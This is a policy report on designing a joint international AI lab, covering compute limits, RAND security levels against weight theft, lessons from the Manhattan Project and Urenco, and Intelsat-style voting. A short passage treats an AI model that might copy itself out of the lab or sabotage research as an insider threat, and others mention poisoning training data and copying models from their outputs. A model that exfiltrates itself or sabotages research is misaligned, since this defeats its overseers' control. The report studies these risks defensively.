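# Designing a joint international AI lab: security, safety research, shared funding and shared benefits

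## The proposal for a single international AI lab

A joint international AI lab is a proposed body, owned by many states, that would develop the most advanced artificial intelligence on their behalf. No such lab exists. In the strictest versions of the proposal, only the joint lab could legally train AI above a set level. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the best-known design.

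A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, its model weights. Setting those numbers takes huge quantities of hardware. Copying them takes a file transfer, and whoever has the copy can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into setting the weights. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and for language models they use a rule of thumb:

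training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces in the training text

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion word-pieces of text takes about 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Proposals for a ban usually state the limit in FLOP because inspectors can find the thousands of specialised chips and the heavy electricity use that a big training run requires, but they cannot detect a clever algorithm this way.

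Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Hausenloy and colleagues cite OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines it more strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The definition matters legally because MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that must give way to a permanent one within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The draft leaves an expert committee to decide whether AGI has arrived.

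Cost is one reason a state might want a joint lab. The largest known AI data centre took about $35 billion in capital, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, and few governments could spend that much alone. A state without a leading AI company also has little say over what those companies build, and may fear that whichever country reaches AGI first will dominate the rest. States may also want to avoid the danger behind the MAGIC proposal, that companies racing each other will build something nobody can control. The United States has the weakest motive because it already leads. MacAskill thinks it might still join for the money, foreign researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips.

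### What MAGIC would be

Hausenloy and colleagues give the lab four characteristics: it is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

MAGIC's exclusivity would depend on a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. National authorities would monitor and audit runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" and, by default, prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold", which only MAGIC could exceed. A footnote suggests 10^24 FLOP as the level at which signatories should stop runs outside MAGIC. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to refuse anything larger and would check on one another's enforcement. Later they would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or cheated.

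Hausenloy and colleagues expect domestic enforcement to be easy because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. This assumes that the company supplying the compute is separate from the one using it. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and two of them, Google and Meta, are also leading AI developers. These two would be responsible for refusing their own jobs, so an inspector would have to come from outside.

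MAGIC would start from the largest models of the day (GPT-4, in 2023) and try to build equally capable systems that it could prove safe. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable; otherwise, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The paper concedes that there is little evidence that safer designs of this kind will work.

The proposal calls for a site as well guarded as any on Earth, in a neutral country such as Singapore, though it also allows for a network of fewer than ten linked labs. A treaty would open membership to every state and share the benefits equitably. The lab's first products would be scientific results from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI would follow only once the lab judged it safe. Many states would take part in the moratorium, but access to the most sensitive research would be much more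 limited.

The MAGIC paper acknowledges that it does not address whether the ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. It offers only a plausible route, in which the United States and a few other countries adopt national moratoria that later grow into a treaty. It also does not include a voting rule, a budget or a formula for dividing the benefits. The proposal is a list of requirements, and most of the design work remains.

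### Related proposals

A few months before MAGIC, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an AI Safety Project that would have no monopoly. It was modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion experiment in France. The Project would gather leading researchers, give them plenty of compute, and borrow advanced models from companies by agreement. Ho and colleagues saw two weaknesses. Companies might refuse access, since a visiting researcher could copy the weights or imitate the model from its outputs. The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier AI. An exclusive mandate would remove both problems, because the joint lab would own the most advanced models and build frontier AI itself, but it would require a worldwide ban on building such models elsewhere.

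*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper first written for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, makes MAGIC part of a wider package. MAGIC would set a "moratorium threshold", again 10^24 FLOP, above which nobody else may train. A company working between that and a lower "danger threshold" would have to show a regulator affirmative evidence of safety. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning detection, alarms and rehearsed procedures for halting a training run or withdrawing a model. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but they did not.

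MacAskill's version is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, with oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A non-member that kept to the limit would count as a state in good standing and receive some of the benefits. The United States would decide most day-to-day matters. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries get most of what they need from real influence over a few big decisions.

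The two plans differ most over speed. MAGIC would not advance until it had proof of safety. Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down later. MacAskill accepts that this brings AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. He calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base", but his proposal is still more useful to someone designing a lab because it is detailed enough to disagree with.

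### Where to draw the compute limit

MAGIC's limit is now out of date, and it was low even when it was proposed. Leading models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP since at least GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the background note to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The proposal would therefore have moved all existing frontier development into the lab and left none to companies. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of in 2026 is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times MAGIC's limit and half of MacAskill's.

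The table shows the main figures and how long each run would take on the largest known data centre, which has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The assumed speed is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, around 40% of the chip's peak.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Time on 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Limit in MAGIC and *Taking control* | 1 hour |
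| 10^25 | Threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | 10 hours |
| 10^26 | Level first passed by Grok 3, February 2025 | 4 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known run | 3 weeks |
| 10^27 | Limit in Intelsat for AGI | 6 weeks |

A compute limit that takes one site six weeks to reach is much easier to police than one it can reach in an hour, but it may miss important models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the statement and McCandlish's view that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers. Under MacAskill's limit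 of 10^27 FLOP, a company could have trained most of that year's Claude models without permission, because each took less than a tenth of the limit.

In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that this is a problem for any treaty that relies on compute alone, because computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov reasonably cautions in a reply that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and a limit in the low 10^26 range might still catch those.

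The limit also has to move, and two pressures push it in opposite directions. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, because better algorithms draw more ability out of the same compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $3 million in 2026. But the number of models over any fixed line keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a regulator must either handle the crowd or raise the threshold. A regulator can raise it and live with the result. A joint lab with an exclusive mandate cannot, because a higher limit releases exactly the models that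 the mandate is there to confine. (Readers of *Taking control* should know that Miotti has the two errors the wrong way round. It is a limit set too high that lets AGI appear outside the lab, and one set too low that holds up harmless work.)

The alternative is to limit what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Each lab would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gave the company's own loss figures but warned that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write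 code and solve science problems. MacAskill's test, whether a model could automate AI research, targets the right danger, but nobody can apply it with confidence before training starts. That matters because Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly in order to intervene before a dangerous system exists. A designer in 2026 probably needs both a low compute limit that triggers inspections and a capability limit that triggers the ban.

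### Why the requirements depend on one another

A joint lab cannot adopt only the most feasible of MAGIC's four characteristics, because the exclusive mandate changes what the other three have to achieve.

Theft is the clearest case, because someone who copied the only advanced model would match the capability of all the treaty's members, whereas if several companies had similar models, the thief would have only one among several. The ban would not stop the thief, because it applies to training and the stolen model is already trained. Research results matter nearly as much. MAGIC's scientists might find ways to get the same ability out of smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could apply such methods to the largest models, and outsiders could also use them to build something dangerous while staying under the limit. MacAskill counts easier security among the advantages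 of a monopoly, and guards would have fewer buildings to watch, but each failure would do far more harm.

The mandate helps safety research most. Building AI more safely takes more time or money, or makes the AI less capable. Researchers call this the safety tax, and a company that accepts it loses ground to rivals that do not. Hausenloy and colleagues say the safer designs they have in mind could not compete with ordinary models given more compute. Research on those designs is therefore worth pursuing at the frontier only if competing development is banned. A ban removes the penalty for caution, but it cannot make the lab careful, because a board that wants quick results can still press ahead.

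Countries outside the joint lab are most vulnerable over how its benefits are shared. A country that dislikes one AI company's terms can now go to another. Under an exclusive mandate, it would have no other supplier of the most advanced systems and would not be allowed to build its own, so it would depend on the joint lab's goodwill. A state that expects nothing from the lab has good reason to steal from it or to train AI in secret, which is partly why Forethought's plan pays non-members. The ban also needs broad support to work, because someone might train AI without a limit in any state that stays outside.

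The monopoly also creates a problem that is missing from MAGIC's list: whoever controls the joint lab controls the only advanced AI there is. MacAskill puts this near the top of his concerns, and it has to come early in any design, right after the locks on the doors. The questions for a designer then run in this order:

1. How does the lab protect its weights and research from thieves, including the most capable states and its own staff?
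2. Who can give orders, and what stops the host state or the largest shareholder from seizing the lab?
3. What makes safety research come first once the competition has gone, and who can halt the work?
4. How much does each member pay, and what happens when one stops paying?
5. What do signatories receive, in what form, and what must the lab never hand over?
6. When two of these requirements conflict, which one gives way?
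7. How close do existing projects and proposals come to meeting them, and can anyone still establish a monopoly?

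## Protecting the lab's models and research from theft

The joint lab's model weights and research would both be worth stealing. The weights of a leading model fill a single file, terabytes in size, that hardly anyone needs to copy. The research is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and much of it is known to staff but not written down. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas someone who steals a training method must still obtain chips and train a model, but can then use the method in every later model.

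*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of secret progress would halve it three times, reducing it by a factor of eight. A thief who stole those methods could train a model just under MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP that everyone else would need 8 × 10^27 FLOP to match.

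The inventory should also include a model's inputs and outputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for protecting both, because an enemy can plant training data that makes a model misbehave later, or use the model's outputs to copy it. A rival that has already caught up has little reason to steal, but it may still want to sabotage the next training run.

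### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most people who discuss this problem use the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the American research organisation RAND wrote after interviewing about 30 experts. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection that would probably stop attackers in that class.

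| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access logs, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Few people near the weights, software that lets staff use a model without copying it, two independent layers of defence |
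| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

The rows for the lower security levels are more reliable than those for the higher ones, because RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the levels above them. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power.

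A joint lab with an exclusive mandate has to aim for SL5. The full $1 billion a state might spend on stealing the lab's best model is about 3% of the price of the largest known data centre. A state can also try repeatedly. RAND's estimates are for a single operation, but the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year. If the lab faced 20 serious attempts a year and stopped 99% of them, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 18% in the first year and 63% over five years.

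Independent layers are meant to make that 1% much lower. If an attacker has a 30% chance of beating any one layer, the chance of beating all of them is about 1 in 11 with two layers, 1 in 120 with four, and 1 in 15,000 with eight. But an administrator who can switch off five of the eight can raise the attacker's chance to about 1 in 37, because only three layers would remain.

Even SL5 means only that a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations. The lab's designers should therefore also settle in advance what the signatories will do if a theft succeeds.

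### How close anyone is

No known developer is near SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart informally estimated from her dealings with the companies that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for 2026, roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers another investigation, which found that neither the labs nor their data centres could stop a state from stealing model weights.

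Anthropic now makes some safeguards, including one of RAND's security levels, depend on other companies doing the same, because a company that acted alone might fall behind its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this change. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to the chief executive. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the policy will make Anthropic itself aim that high. A joint lab with an exclusive mandate could not use competition to justify weaker security.

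The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, who lead a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs. They want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a lab could put it in place within six months of deciding to. Some of the work has to start years earlier. The draft's secure rooms follow US rules for handling top intelligence material, with soundproof walls, radio shielding and no wireless devices. Chip makers also have to add security features before a design goes to the factory, and current chips lack some of the protection needed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor to help protect their memory, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A joint lab founded in 2027 could hardly reach SL5 before 2029 or 2030, unless it took over sites where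 this work had already begun.

Running a finished model securely is much easier than developing one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for SL5 sites that only run trained models, and says engineers could build one today with proven technology. Data would pass through one-way links, the software would stay fixed, and very few people could enter. A research lab cannot work like this because its staff change the software every day. But the joint lab could move each finished model into such a site and use less valuable copies for everyday experiments. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, says security costs less when it is built into a new site than when it is added to an old one, which is a reason to decide early.

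Once SL5 is in place, its main drawback is slower work. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest clearance in a secure room at all times. Covering one room around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff, not counting cover for illness and holidays. They would also rescreen everyone with this clearance every 13 months, so a lab with 500 such people would need to complete about nine checks a week. Protecting research secrets is even harder on staff. At the top levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

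### MAGIC's measures, one at a time

Hausenloy and colleagues list many of the measures that RAND recommends, but they do not say which attackers each one would stop. Isolation from the internet is the most effective, because it shuts out amateurs and nearly all criminals and makes a routine state operation much harder. A top-priority state operation can still get through, as when the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme even though the computers that controlled them had no internet connection.

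An isolated lab still has to let some data out, or nobody could use its results. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in an inner enclave with a physical cap on outgoing data. Copying out a two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, but six months at one megabit a second, which gives the guards time to notice. The slower line can still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research staff but far too little for millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps, and some thought them both useless and crippling. The transfer times support using a cap to protect weights, but a cap does not protect research, because a two-page note on a training method can leave over the slower line in a twentieth of a second.

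MAGIC's specialised hardware would encrypt data. In the version Thiergart and colleagues want, the chips would decrypt the weights only internally, so a hacker who controls the server or a thief who steals a disk would get nothing readable. This protects well against SL3 attackers and many SL4 ones. It fails if someone tampered with the chip at the factory, and it does not stop authorised users from misusing their access to the model.

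Patrols, cameras and biometric locks keep out burglars and visiting spies, but they would not stop an army or an employee with a valid pass.

Compartments, which limit each researcher to one part of the work, are the main defence for research secrets, because a bribed or careless employee can give away only that part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their whole framework around them. Compartments work badly against a traitor near the top, since somebody has to see how the parts fit together. They also work badly for ideas that fit in a sentence. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. AI assistants cause a newer problem, because a coding tool that can read the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another.

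Background checks and lifestyle monitoring catch people with debts, criminal ties or a grudge, and monitoring may reveal an employee who has come under pressure since joining. But a trained agent with a clean record passes, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk from foreign agents. Hausenloy and colleagues make their monitoring sound more routine than it is. They cite CERN's clearances, but CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its scientific results. They also say that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the finances and psychological fitness of nuclear scientists, but the agency advises governments on insider threats, and the governments monitor their own staff. The joint lab would have to build a monitoring service that no international scientific body has had.

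Non-disclosure agreements are most useful for stopping staff from talking carelessly, which is a serious source of leaks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including staff who let things slip at conferences and parties. MAGIC would back the agreements with prison sentences, but an international organisation has no criminal courts, and its staff usually have immunity for their official acts. The treaty would have to require every signatory to make disclosure a crime, and require the lab to waive immunity when someone breaks the rule. Neither the agreements nor the penalties would deter a spy who plans to return home before the theft is discovered.

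The non-compete terms are the weakest item on MAGIC's list. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce them. More importantly, the exclusive mandate would already forbid other frontier labs, so the employer to worry about would be a government running a secret project, and it would willingly hire someone in breach of contract.

The remaining option is a neutral site. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. A host that doesn't spy on the lab would make it easier to secure, because RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. But other countries could still spy on a lab at a neutral site. Vienna, where the IAEA is based, has had many foreign spies since the Cold War. IAPS considers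 sites outside the West more exposed, and a small host could not defend the lab against a great power and might even seize it itself.

MAGIC's fallback, a network of fewer than ten labs, would reduce what anyone could gain by seizing one lab, but it would give thieves more sites to target. The network may also be impractical. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each weight enclave, the secure area that holds a model's weights, within one building and move large files between buildings on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this could rule out training a model across several sites, and they do not know whether any long-distance link can be secured against a leading state.

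### Vetting people from many countries

Governments vet people using their own police, tax and intelligence records. A lab with staff from 30 countries would need records from 30 governments. Some would be incomplete, and some would come from intelligence services that want to place an agent in the lab.

Alliances such as NATO usually let each member clear its own nationals, and the other members accept that clearance. This catches people with criminal records or money troubles, but it cannot catch a spy sent by the government that issued the clearance. It also exposes every member to one country's mistakes. For example, American officials relied on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been a communist in his youth and was spying for the Soviet Union when he came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944.

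The alternative is for one state to clear everyone. In a lab led by the United States, that would mean American clearances, which Thiergart calls too slow for the AI industry. It would also give one member a file on every scientist and a veto over every appointment. A joint vetting office looks better. Officers from several member states would apply one standard, interview candidates and referees in person, and have a treaty right to search each member's records. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and suggest that firms may need classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. The joint lab has an advantage over a private company here because a treaty can grant those powers from the start.

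Even good vetting would miss some spies, so the lab has to assume that it employs some. The usual precaution is to let nobody handle the weights alone. Suppose 50 people are allowed to handle them in pairs, and two of the 50 work for the same foreign service. If the lab picks pairs at random, both will be spies in one session out of 1,225 on average. A lab that holds 1,000 sessions a year would have a 56% chance of pairing the two spies at least once that year. Choosing each pair from different countries, preferably ones unfriendly to each other, lowers the risk because it is harder for one service to recruit in both. Some risk remains because a service can recruit foreigners. Theodore Hall, another Soviet source at Los Alamos, was an American from New York.

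The severity of this problem depends on which countries join. The first five founders in MacAskill's proposal already share intelligence closely. But the United States and China might champion MAGIC, and each would assume that the other's scientists report to their own government. A lab that includes both should be designed as if every member government will learn whatever its nationals learn. It could still use hardware and mixed pairs to keep the weights from all of them, but it could not expect to keep a training method from any government whose citizens work on it. This is a good reason for MAGIC's plan to keep most signatories away from the most sensitive research, though the excluded states will want something in return.

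The models may need vetting too. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy itself out of the lab or sabotage research as another form of insider. Most defences against spies also help against such a model, but the first draft of their standard has no measures specific to AI.

### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrets can last if the owner tries hard enough. Their evidence, given in a footnote, is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They write that the American military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The secret actually ended in August 1945, when the United States used the bomb and published a technical account within days. Until then, the project hid the bomb from the public and the enemy, largely by dividing the work so that most workers didn't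 know what they were making.

The Manhattan Project's security did not keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. At least five people inside the project, or 0.004% of its workforce, spied for Moscow. Fuchs and Hall each passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Neither man spied for money, so monitoring their bank accounts would have revealed little.

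The comparison also understates the risk to the joint lab, which could fare much worse than the Manhattan Project even if its security were as good. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It didn't save more time because Soviet engineers still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a training method similarly needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product.

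### Urenco and the sealed centrifuge

Urenco is a closer precedent because several states own it and it guards a dangerous technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam. He worked for a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, not for Urenco itself. Despite his limited clearance, he soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague grew suspicious and reported him. In 1975 the firm moved him to other work, and that December he left for Pakistan and stayed there. He had the designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.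 Pakistan used both to build its enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Isolated computers would have made no difference. Managers who needed a translator ignored the limits of the clearance system. The subcontractor was the easiest way in, as a contractor was at Anthropic in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues propose writing the same security terms into the contracts of subcontractors and their suppliers. The joint lab would need that rule, and also someone with the authority to refuse an uncleared person who has the right skills, even when a project is late.

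Urenco's owners later changed what they share. Plants in France and New Mexico now use centrifuges supplied as "black boxes" by a jointly owned manufacturer. The local operator runs them and collects the enriched uranium but has no access to the designs or internal parts. The joint lab could supply its models to member states in the same way, on sealed server racks that let users query the models without access to the weights.

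The idea has three weaknesses. A state could keep a rack for years and take it apart, and current chips do not resist that kind of attack, so the racks would have to stay under the lab's own guards for now. A model's answers can also help train an imitation, whereas enriched uranium reveals little about the centrifuge that made it. Finally, a black box protects a design only from customers, not from people on the supplier's side, as Khan was.

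### Testing the defences

The lab needs to have people try to steal from it before it holds anything valuable. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for tests by elite outside teams that have substantial funding, know the design and are allowed to play the part of an employee. At SL4, RAND adds staged attempts to remove weights and requires testers to have experience with intelligence agencies. Companies have aimed lower. For example, Anthropic tested its main security standard against non-state attackers under the May 2025 version of its policy, which has since been replaced.

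A standard data-centre security certificate would not be enough for the lab, because common standards were not written with AI training sites in mind (FAI, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026). The American government's study, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), was still a draft in July 2026. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field should do. These leaders ranked standards for top-tier test attacks second for value for money. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, though the ranking came from the people they consulted. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance. The joint lab could have its own version, a treaty clause that names the penalty for a member caught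 doing either.

A joint lab will have difficulty choosing security testers because the best ones work for the member states' intelligence services, and each service has a reason to keep its best discovery to itself. The lab can partly address this by having several rival teams test a full-scale copy of the site that contains worthless weights, then comparing the flaws they report. If one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of them, so about five remain. If only five flaws appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 60, of which the teams have found 30. Either the site has many more flaws or a team is withholding some, and in both cases the lab should keep the real weights off the site.

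## Dividing control so that no member can take over the lab

A member state that can take over the joint lab doesn't need to steal its models. It could outvote the other members, seize the buildings on its territory, or use its own law to give orders to the staff. MAGIC has no voting rule, so a designer has to start from MacAskill's plan and from Intelsat, the satellite organisation he based it on.

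### How Intelsat shared out its votes

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to work with partners because it wanted developing countries to welcome the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share of the votes at 60.1% in 1964. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American total.

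Each founder's share shrank as new members joined, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17%. Forethought says this kept the United States at or above 50.5%. That doesn't quite fit a starting share of 60.1%, because a 17% reduction would have left the United States with 49.9%, less than a majority. Starting at 61% would have left it with 50.6%, so its true starting share was probably close to 61%.

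A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States, with 61% of the votes, could decide them alone. For fourteen important matters, the founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States therefore needed 73.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least 4% from Europe.

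A few of these matters needed a margin of only 8.5 points once members had argued over them for 60 days: the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch for the network's first stages. Canada, Japan and Australia could together supply exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. None of the fourteen could pass without the United States, because all the other members together held only 39%. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

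The United States also ran the system through Comsat, the American company that cast the country's votes and served as Intelsat's manager. Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and picked the contractors, though the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Whoever manages a joint lab would have the same advantage, since the other members can vote only on the options they see.

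The allies accepted all this because the treaty was temporary. It called for a conference in 1969 on permanent rules, which were meant to take effect by January 1970. The old rules stayed in force until the new ones took effect in February 1973, so the delay suited the Americans.

The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), capped each member at 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. The other governors on the board split any votes above the cap equally. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. On a board of 20, the United States could block a two-thirds majority alone, but 17 governors could still overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition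 that ended in 1979.

Forethought explains that the United States was willing to give up influence later because it cared most about the early choices and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to accept such a deal, and even less reason to honour it if AGI arrived during the temporary period. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent rules but does not say what happens if the talks fail. A designer could add a default that hurts the strongest member, such as cutting its votes to 40% on the day the deadline passes.

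### MacAskill's two-thirds rule

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, allocates votes by equity, meaning each investor's share of the project. The United States gets 52% and the eight other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for states in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote.

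The United States would therefore win every ordinary vote. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and how much that limits the United States depends on who owns the other shares. The plan is unclear on whether the reserved 10% carries votes. It ties votes to equity, which these states would have, but it lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. The table covers both readings and assumes that shares without a voting owner are not counted.

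| Who holds the 23%, and whether the reserved 10% votes | Equity that votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold it, reserved shares vote | 100% | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Countries hold it, reserved shares don't vote | 90% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Companies hold it, reserved shares vote | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Companies hold it, reserved shares don't vote | 67% | 77.6% | None |

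In the third row, the United States' share of the vote is 52 ÷ 77, just above two-thirds. It reaches two-thirds whenever the voting equity falls to 78% or less. The project would begin in that position, because nobody can vote with the 23% until somebody buys it. On the first day, the United States could therefore make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Once the 23% is sold, the same thing would happen only if companies bought nearly all of it, which may look unlikely.

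The main text of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The draft treaty in its appendix leaves out this second safeguard. Under this rule, the United States would have to persuade five other founders. With only its four English-speaking partners, it would be one vote short, and the four founders from the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block a decision by voting together. Anyone turning the draft into law should restore this clause.

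A designer could also require decisions to win two-thirds of all equity, counting shares that carry no vote. The Americans would then always be 14.7 points short. But if companies held the 23% and the reserved shares did not vote, only 67% would remain to meet a threshold of 66.7%, so almost any founder could block every decision. The founders' clause is the better fix because it does not depend on who buys the shares.

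Both rules cover only decisions that the treaty calls major. MacAskill's list of these includes the choice of company to build the AI, the release of models or weights, and limits on the values that developers train into a model, which he wants in order to prevent an AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The list does not mention who runs the lab or who may use an unreleased model inside it. The second omission is serious because a model that can do AI research or plan a cyberattack is useful to its owner long before any public release. Under the plan as written, the United States could probably decide by itself who uses such a model inside the lab.

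### Data centres and kill switches

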